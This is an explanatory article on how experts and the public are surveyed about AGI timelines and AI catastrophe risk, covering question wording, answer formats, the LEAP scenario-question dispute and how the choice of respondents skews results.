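# Asking experts and the public about AGI timelines and AI catastrophe: surveys, workshops, visual exercises and citizens' assemblies

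## What these exercises ask, and why people are asked at all

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Governments, companies and researchers want to know when it may arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. Since the early 1970s, one way to find out has been to ask people, at first computer scientists and later also skilled forecasters and members of the public. Organisers collect the answers through questionnaires, workshops, charts and citizens' assemblies.

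An AGI timeline is one person's spread of probability over the years in which AGI might arrive. People often reduce it to a single year, the one by which they give AGI a 50% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, defines an AI catastrophe as an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers also use a looser figure called p(doom), a person's probability that AI ends very badly. It has no agreed outcome or time period, so two people who both say 20% may be estimating the chances of different events.

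### No past cases to count

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking up how often similar drivers have crashed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use this example to explain a reference class, the set of past events used to calculate a frequency. The risk from asteroids is harder to estimate because there is no record of an impact that ended a civilisation. But thousands of small impacts are on record, and scientists can extrapolate from them to the rare large ones because the system is purely physical.

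Neither route works for AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object, fairly, that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that historical analogies are of limited value for AGI because it has no precedent. Language models largely drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under the researchers' direction.

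The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* (2018) tells assessors to use the frequency of similar past outcomes where relevant and reliable data exist, and otherwise to obtain the probability from expert judgement. Experts in other fields have given such judgements on subjects including nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), although the volcanologists on Montserrat had other eruptions to learn from.

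A probability for AGI by 2040 is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is that AGI will arrive by then. It cannot be a frequency, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once. On a strict frequency reading, its probability would be either 0 or 1, as would the probability of heads for a coin tossed exactly once, whatever the coin's bias. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different degrees of belief without either having miscounted anything.

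### What a percentage or a timeline commits a person to

Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe happens before 2100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a betting analysis, which defines her degree of belief as the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If the bet pays £100 if the catastrophe happens, that price is £10. But after a catastrophe she may be dead or have no use for £100. The usual fix is to use the price she considers fair, whether or not she would ever place the bet.

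Degrees of belief vary from person to person, but each person's beliefs must be consistent. A man who gives 10% for a catastrophe before 2050 and only 5% for one before 2100 has contradicted himself, because the second period contains the first. An opponent can exploit this with tickets that pay £100 if catastrophe comes before the stated year, selling him the 2050 ticket for £10 and buying the 2100 ticket from him for £5. If catastrophe comes before 2050, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel. If it comes later in the century, only the opponent collects. In every case the man loses at least £5. Organisers can check for such contradictions on the day they collect the answers, but passing these checks proves little, since consistent answers can still be badly wrong.

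A timeline combines many such statements into one curve. For example, an AI researcher in late 2026 might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2038 and 75% by 2055. Her median is 2038, and her lower and upper quartiles are 2031 and 2055. She thinks there is an even chance that AGI arrives between those quartiles. The last 25% covers everything after 2055, including the chance that AGI never comes. A newspaper report that she "predicts AGI in 2038" would leave out most of this. A colleague might share her median but put his upper quartile at 2041, and the two would disagree sharply about how long the world may have to wait.

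Three points do not determine the whole curve either. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) notes that experts are often comfortable giving only a median and quartiles, and that infinitely many curves with very different tails pass through the same three points. If an analyst fits a curve to the researcher's answers and reads off a 5% chance of AGI by 2028, that 5% depends a good deal on which curve the analyst chose.

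A group's forecasts also have a median and quartiles, which readers easily confuse with those of one person's forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, with quartiles of 0.25% and 12%. Those quartiles describe how far the experts differed from one another, not how unsure any one expert was.

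### Drawing out a belief, and discussing it

Elicitation is a procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as numbers or distributions. Numbers matter because people can mean very different probabilities by the same word. Morgan (2014), in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, reports that when members of a committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put probabilities to the word "likely", the lowest probability they thought the word could cover varied between members by four orders of magnitude.

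Much of the skill lies in the order of the questions. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of asking a colleague who has driven to the airport many times how long the drive could take. The colleague first says 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he recalls that it once took 60 and he missed his flight, so he raises his maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the shortest time, followed by the probability that the drive takes less than 60 minutes (0.98) or more than 40 (0.65). He leaves the best estimate until last because people who start with one value tend to adjust too little from it. Asking about past drives helped the colleague correct his maximum, but AGI has no past cases to ask about, so an interviewer has to rely on arguments and partial evidence.

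Deliberation is a discussion in which participants receive information, exchange reasons and may revise their views. It requires other people and can end in a recommendation without a number, whereas a person can complete an elicitation alone without explaining the numbers they give.

Some exercises do both. In an expert workshop, a small group meets with a facilitator to review the evidence and agree on probabilities. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) gives four to eight experts as the typical size and describes the steps in a medical case. The experts discuss a dossier of evidence, get some technical training, and each give a median with a lower and an upper value. They then try to agree on what a rational observer would believe with all the information and after hearing the whole discussion, so the agreed figure may not match any expert's own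 belief.

### Three aims that need different exercises

Organisers may want to measure what people believe, to improve those beliefs, or to let the public say what risk it will accept. Reports of results often don't distinguish between these aims, though an exercise can achieve one and fail at another.

A survey is the natural tool for measurement. A one-off survey puts the same questions to many people once. A repeated panel goes back to the same people, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has done since 2025, so that a shift in the answers is less likely to come from a change in who answered. Such a survey succeeds if the people who answered resemble the people it is meant to describe, understood the question in the same way, and would have given much the same answers a week later. It can meet all these conditions even if the respondents are wrong.

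Improving beliefs takes argument and evidence, so workshops and tournaments suit it better. The organiser also chooses participants differently. Morgan wants them to cover all the major perspectives in a field rather than form a statistically representative sample. Success here means accuracy, which agreement doesn't guarantee, because discussion can lead a group to share an error. Forecasts about AGI may take decades to check, and nobody could check a forecast of extinction if it came true.

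It is also doubtful that such forecasts can be very accurate. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for predicting it, especially when outcomes depend on individual and social behaviour. His warning applies to AGI, which depends on investment, regulation and the decisions of a few companies as well as on computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that probabilities of extinction by AI amount to guesses. They say a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement, and that only personal judgement is available for extinction by AI. They point to the XPT, where the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments), even after participants had spent months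 trying to persuade each other. They conclude that governments should not base policy on such figures, but they do not object to forecasting as research.

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. According to the summary attached to her post, stating beliefs as probabilities lets others track who is consistently right about AI progress, and the numbers complement scenario planning without replacing it. This is a good defence of forecasts about next year's AI systems, but a much weaker one of a figure on extinction by 2100, for which no track record will ever build up. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection hardly applies to measuring opinion, because if the median AI expert says 3%, that is a fact about AI experts, however good or bad it is as a forecast.

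The third aim concerns values. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still reach different conclusions, because they weigh security against innovation differently. One person might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for the sake of faster medical research and another might refuse, without either being wrong about the facts. Knowing how to train a neural network gives nobody a special right to make that choice for everyone else. A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. It makes sense to judge an assembly by whether the selection was fair, whether the members heard the competing cases and had time to think, and whether their recommendations follow from the reasons they gave, rather than by their guesses about when AGI will arrive.

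Visual exercises can serve any of these aims. Participants answer by placing, drawing or colouring something on a private or shared chart. In the "roulette method", which *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes briefly, each participant distributes chips among bins to form a histogram. If each bin is a decade, the histogram shows how likely the participant thinks AGI is to arrive in each one.

### An early survey: Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13

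Polls on machine intelligence are older than the term AGI. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 41% of 123 participants said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines would never do so.

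Both polls appear in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll between November 2012 and May 2013. They wrote to four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them sceptical of large claims; participants in two conferences on AGI, who were committed to the idea; members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. To avoid loaded terms, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist. The table gives the median year in each group.

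| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 matches the median for the AGI conference participants, who were a fifth of the people invited but more than two-fifths of those who answered. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. The dates in the 90% column are also slightly too early, because Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 respondents who ticked "never" for it.

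Respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)"; the AGI participants gave it 24% and the most-cited authors 8%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that others had stayed away for the same reason, and pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email to respond. Three did, far too few to show whether the worry was justified.

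Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. A few lines later, they argued that experts think superintelligence is likely within decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this is reason enough to study its impact. That step treats the poll as a forecast, if a cautious one. As a fallback that doesn't rely on the poll, they added that they knew of no compelling reason to expect AI progress to halt, or superintelligent systems to be good for humanity.

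The survey predates today's language models by years, and later surveys, above all the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), have replaced it as evidence of what researchers think. Its median respondent gave a 10% chance that such a machine would exist by 2022. The absence of one does not refute that forecast, which left a 90% chance that none would exist by then.

### The order of work

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires the same steps for every method of expert judgement: defining the question, selecting the experts, deciding how they will express their answers, reviewing the evidence, conducting the elicitation in a way that limits bias, and recording the reasons. An exercise on AGI or AI catastrophe follows similar steps. The organiser words the question and its conditions, chooses who will answer, and decides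 whether they will fill in a form or mark a chart or board. Experts may then argue and revise their numbers, while citizens deliberate on what they would accept. Afterwards the organiser finds out whether the exercise changed anyone's mind, combines the answers while still showing how widely they vary, and checks any forecasts that have come due against what happened.

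## Wording the question: definitions, conditions and answer formats

Anyone who writes a question about AGI has to decide which event counts, by when it must happen, what respondents should assume in the meantime and in what form they should answer. Some of these choices have shifted the results by decades. The clearest evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which often assigns respondents at random to different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the answers of large groups is almost certainly caused by the questionnaire.

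AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run ESPAI four times, inviting researchers who recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and the corresponding year for all occupations.

| Fielded | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
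| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 100 years away (median answer) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 100 years in the top row is the median of the individual answers, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts calculated the other dates by merging everyone's answers into one curve, so the 2016 entry for occupations is not strictly comparable with those below it. Some accounts give 2059 for tasks in 2022, which is the figure AI Impacts first published. It changed by a year after revisions to the code and data cleaning. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that this had no notable effect on opinion.

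AI Impacts published the December 2024 edition of its survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 edition had 1,198 more respondents. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The answers were more than 18 months old on publication, so they are evidence only of what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

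### The event

In October 2026 the online outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers using an undemanding definition of AGI, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists and another 43.7% expected one within five years. That spring, LEAP's experts had given a median date of 2050 for AGI under a far more demanding definition. The same researcher could consistently give both answers, but the samples also differ and the Cybernews one is small, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

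In ESPAI, AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence" instead of using the term AGI. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which covered only most professions. The difference may help explain why the 2016 ESPAI gave a date 21 years later than their survey did, although the two surveys also reached different people.

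AI Impacts tells respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. For its questions on narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, it counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. A job may be automatable long before any employer automates it, so a respondent who imagines robots at work in every hospital will give a later date than one who imagines a successful demonstration.

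Other respondents get a question on "full automation of labor". AI Impacts defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation as the point when every occupation is fully automatable. The same instructions on juries and feasibility apply.

In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and 774 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close, because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and, on Portfolio's figures, 56 years in December 2024. At a 10% chance, the 2023 gap was only ten years, with dates of 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation.

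Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they list several possibilities. Only the question on tasks opens with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Having just thought about specific jobs, they may find full automation harder to believe in. Some people may also take "occupations" to include physical work and "tasks" to mean desk work, or may answer about adoption despite being told not to. To separate these explanations, AI Impacts would have to change one feature at a time, for example by asking about occupations without asking about specific jobs first.

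The 2023 survey supports two different dates for when AI researchers expect machines to surpass people: 2047 and 2116. Most coverage reports the earlier one. Neither date is a better measure of what researchers think, so anyone who quotes one should also quote the other.

Questions about catastrophe need definitions just as much. ESPAI's main question covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who gives extinction 1% and a permanent loss of human control 9% should answer 10%, and a headline about a 10% chance of extinction would overstate her extinction estimate tenfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of catastrophe counts only deaths, so it would exclude an AI takeover that killed no one, which ESPAI's question would include.

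Some researchers object to the subject of such questions as well as their wording. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in ESPAI and told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. He has a point, since people who read several questions about extinction may come to find it normal to assign it a probability. But his refusal doesn't show whether this raises the probabilities they give.

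### The period and the condition

In 2023 the main extinction question had no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version limited the period to the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%. As Grace points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, a 5% chance within 100 years means a chance of at least 5% over all time. Equal medians are consistent with this, particularly as different people answered each version. The researchers may think that such a disaster will come within a century if it comes at all, or they may have hardly noticed the deadline. To find out, an organiser could ask one group about the next ten years, since someone who still answers 5% is probably not paying attention to the period.

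A condition is something respondents are asked to assume when they answer. When AI Impacts sets the condition that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", a researcher who thinks a war may well halt the production of advanced chips has to leave the war out of her forecast. Her answer will be earlier than the date she expects, so reporting it as her prediction would misrepresent her view.

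AI Impacts also asks what the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be, on the condition that such intelligence will exist. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for the worst outcome, based on 2,704 answers. The mean was higher (16.2%) on a question without the condition, although one would expect the condition to raise the figure. For example, a researcher who sees a 50% chance that machines ever reach this level, a 10% chance of disaster if they do, and no danger from weaker AI should answer 10% with the condition and 5% without it. The two questions don't cover exactly the same outcomes, which may explain some of the difference. Respondents may also give the worst outcome a lower probability because they have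 to divide 100% among five outcomes.

The extinction questions don't specify what governments will do. One researcher may give 1% because she thinks advanced AI is harmless, and another because he expects governments to ban it in time. The same estimate can therefore support opposite policies. A reader commenting on *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, an essay by the political commentator Richard Hanania, made this point and concluded that low estimates are no argument against regulation. The organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk used ESPAI's question but added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded". If respondents take that word to rule out government intervention, they are answering a different question from the one the researchers answered.

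### The answer format

An organiser can ask for a timeline by naming probabilities and asking for years, as in "By what year do you see a 50% chance?", or by naming years and asking for probabilities, as in "How likely is it within 20 years?" In ESPAI, half the respondents get the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the years. The other half get fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supply the probabilities. Each respondent sees only one format throughout. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each respondent's three points, then averages the curves, giving the two halves equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

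In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who supplied years for given probabilities put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those who supplied probabilities for given years put a 50% chance on it within 34 years. Both earlier editions found a gap in the same direction. The format should make no difference, because a person with a settled timeline could use it to answer either question. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate.

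One possible reason is that some people doubt the event will ever happen. A doubter who is asked how likely it is within 50 years can answer 30%. But if she is asked for the year by which she is 90% sure it will have happened, and she doesn't believe there is one, she has to make one up or leave the answer blank. Fixed periods may also influence answers, since a respondent who sees "50 years" may suppose that it is a typical answer.

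The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the much-discussed 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still real, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and even the half of the 2023 respondents whose format produced later dates gave a forecast below the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Comparisons between surveys with different formats are much less reliable. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the format that produced earlier dates in ESPAI.

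Letting respondents answer with any percentage also makes the median hard to interpret, because people like round numbers. If many people answer 5% and many others 10%, the median stays at 5% until just over half the respondents give 10% or more, so a small shift in opinion can double it. In the December 2024 edition, the median answer to the main extinction question was 10%, twice the 5% of 2023, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a chance of at least 10%. In December 2024, 51% did across three versions of the question. The quartiles, which Hanania reports as 1% and 25%, give a better idea of the answers than the median does.

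Format had a far larger effect among the public. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a survey that the institute published in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as odds of 1 in some number, beside examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. Bouchard reports only the medians, not the number of respondents behind each. Both the format and the examples changed, so the result can't show which mattered more.

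A co-author of the LEAP report replied to Bouchard that this is a problem of measuring very low probabilities, separate from question wording. That seems right but incomplete. On a percentage scale, 1% feels tiny, and most people would have to stop and think before writing 0.001%. With a lightning strike for comparison, they easily give answers in the millionths. But probably few of these people had a number in mind before they saw a scale, so neither median justifies a headline about what the public believes.

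Other formats don't use probabilities. In the December 2024 ESPAI, according to Portfolio, 46% of researchers rated the prospect of a very powerful AI with badly set goals as a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. These results can all be true. A person may think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still name deepfakes first when asked what worries her, because deepfakes already exist.

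### LEAP's scenario question

When the institute wrote the first LEAP survey in 2025, it wanted to score its panellists' forecasts later, but nobody will be able to look up in 2030 whether AI progress has been "rapid". So it described three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each as the best match. The panel's vote in 2030 will settle the question, a method researchers call intersubjective resolution.

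In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the panellists had forecast the scenario's share of votes, not its probability. Bouchard compared this with an election, in which a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

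The pseudonymous blogger titotal took up the criticism in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. A simplified version of titotal's example shows how far the two numbers can drift apart. Take a panellist who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 20% of them to choose "rapid" anyway, because people differ about what counts. The share of votes she should expect is

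0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%.

Her honest answer to LEAP's question is therefore about 36%, although she gives rapid progress only a 23% chance. She doesn't expect the vote to come out at 36%, which is an average of two very different results. It is her best answer only because the institute scores forecasts by squared error, which rewards giving the average. If the institute scored them by the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer would be 20%, the result she thinks more likely.

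The institute could use the same sum to work back from an answer to a forecast. If a colleague with the same view of the panel answers 23%, then 0.2 + 0.7 × p = 0.23, where p is his own probability of rapid progress, so p is about 4%. But the institute would need to know each panellist's view of the panel, because one might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel completely, and another because he thinks its members will choose at random whatever happens.

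Probably few panellists did such sums in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said that he had misread it. Some people probably forecast the vote while others gave their own probability, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design with an imaginary panellist, Bob, who will say that progress is rapid no matter what happens. Karger argued that asking Bob to predict his colleagues' answers is more useful than asking for his own opinion, and that the institute can reward him for an accurate prediction. titotal accepts that questions need to be scoreable, but argues convincingly that one number can't show both what Bob thinks about AI and what he thinks about the panel. It would be better to ask Bob first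 for his probability of each scenario, and then separately for his forecast of the vote.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence and don't depend on this question, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report stands. The corrected sentence is accurate, but the survey still contains no figure for how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

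Bouchard also criticised the scenarios. Even in the slow one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, whereas forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. No scenario describes a standstill. A panellist who expects one has to choose "slow", and after reading all three may come to regard a good deal of progress as the minimum. The co-author replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The label is usable on that reading, but the scenarios could still affect panellists' expectations. To test this, the institute would have to give some panellists a set that has a slowest scenario with less progress, and compare the answers.

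### From a conditional date to a plain one

In April and May 2026 the institute asked LEAP about AGI itself, again with the panel as judge. This time it asked for a real probability, the chance that before 2100 more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same post describes the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so anyone who quotes the result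 should say which definition they mean.

In several ways this is an easier target than ESPAI's high-level machine intelligence, which must also do physical work, and do it more cheaply than people, yet LEAP's date is later. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. ESPAI's respondents had given a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042. The surveys differ in who answered, how they answered and how the organisers combined the results, and evidently these differences can outweigh a difference in definition.

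Reporting that experts expect AGI in 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the question's condition is not met. The chance that the panel will recognise AGI by a given year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' figures imply a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so a straight line between the two puts the crossing point at the end of 2057. The true crossing point is probably a little earlier, because the quartiles suggest that the yearly chance is already falling by then. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047,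 so their figures imply a 40% chance by 2047.

Even the 80% is a forecast about the panel. A panellist may think AGI is 90% likely before 2100 but expect the panel to keep arguing over whether AGI has arrived. Nobody knows who will sit on the panel in 2070, or whether it will still exist.

The calculation is exact for a single person but only approximate for group medians, because the expert with the median answer on whether AGI will come may not be the one with the median answer on when. Medians cause a similar problem in the 2023 ESPAI, which required each respondent's probabilities for five outcomes to add up to 100%. The five means also add up to 100%, but the five medians add up to only 75%.

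Three imaginary experts show how calculating a date from group medians can shift it. The first gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2040 and an upper quartile of 2050. The second gives 80%, 2060 and 2080, and the third gives 100%, 2050 and 2065. The group medians are 80%, 2050 and 2065, the same as in LEAP, so the calculation above puts the 50% chance of AGI at 2057 or 2058. Calculated individually, the third expert reaches a 50% chance in 2050 and the second in 2070, while the first does not reach 50% before 2100. The middle expert's date is therefore 2070, some 12 years later than the date calculated from the group medians. The institute can avoid the problem by converting each panellist's answers into a single date before taking the median.

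## Choosing who answers, and how far the groups differ

A group's median depends on who is in the group. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 domain experts and general forecasters because they disagreed about AI. The "concerned" participants, all of them domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The "skeptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. An organiser who invited only the concerned participants would have reported a risk about 170 times higher than one who invited only the skeptical ones.

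Few organisers choose people for their opinions, as the institute did here. But a narrow invitation list or a low response rate can accidentally skew a group's opinions just as much.

### What each group can know

AI researchers know what current methods can do, where they fail and which problems have resisted years of work, but most know this about only one part of their field. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that a specialist in computer vision is no more an expert in AI safety than a software developer is in cybersecurity. The argument favors Yampolskiy's own position, since he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and many of his colleagues put it far lower. But he is right that the expertise doesn't transfer automatically. Training neural networks also doesn't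 teach researchers how much money investors will provide or what governments will forbid.

People who work at AI companies see new systems before outsiders do. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model, its staff could study it, while most forecasters had only published accounts. Staff may also own shares in their companies, and they work with colleagues who have bet their careers on rapid progress. Their leaders have made bold public forecasts. According to a list compiled by the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might come in five to ten years.

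When someone at an AI company warns of extinction, it is hard to tell whether they have inside knowledge or something to sell. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, many people took his post for a blunder or marketing. The post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and a commercial motive does not explain his estimate well. Neither estimate shows what the typical AI company employee thinks, because journalists quote people who are prominent or alarming.

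Safety specialists know the arguments about catastrophe best, including the replies to the usual objections. But students who found those arguments weak probably went into other fields. A high median estimate among specialists could therefore mean that studying the arguments convinces people, or only that those who weren't convinced did not become specialists.

Economists know how slowly earlier technologies spread and what limits growth. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different things from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast it will come. So an economist may be the best person to ask how such systems will affect wages, even without special insight into when they will arrive.

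Superforecasters have shown that they can weigh evidence in unfamiliar subjects. Most of those on the institute's panels earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of forecasters in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest earned it through high accuracy on a public forecasting site. They proved their skill on geopolitical questions that organisers could soon score, but nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2100.

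Members of the public know their own working lives and what risks they would accept. Most have no basis for estimating when AGI will arrive, so it would be odd to treat their median estimate as a forecast. Their expectations still matter to policymakers, because voters who think a technology is decades away have little reason to support rules for it now.

### Who gets the invitation, and who replies

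Suppose an organiser writes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are worried and would give catastrophe a 20% chance, while the other 800 would give it 1%. The median for all 1,000 is 1%. If 30% of the worried researchers reply and only 5% of the others, the organiser receives 60 answers of 20% and 40 answers of 1%, and reports a median of 20%, with no way to tell from the replies alone that worried researchers are over-represented.

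About 10% of the people invited to take the latest ESPAI answered it, and the rate for the Field survey was also about 10%. With rates this low, differences between the people who answer and those who don't could skew the results a lot. A low rate doesn't prove that a result is skewed, since the two groups may think much alike. To find out, an organiser has to compare them on something known about both, such as age, employer or published work.

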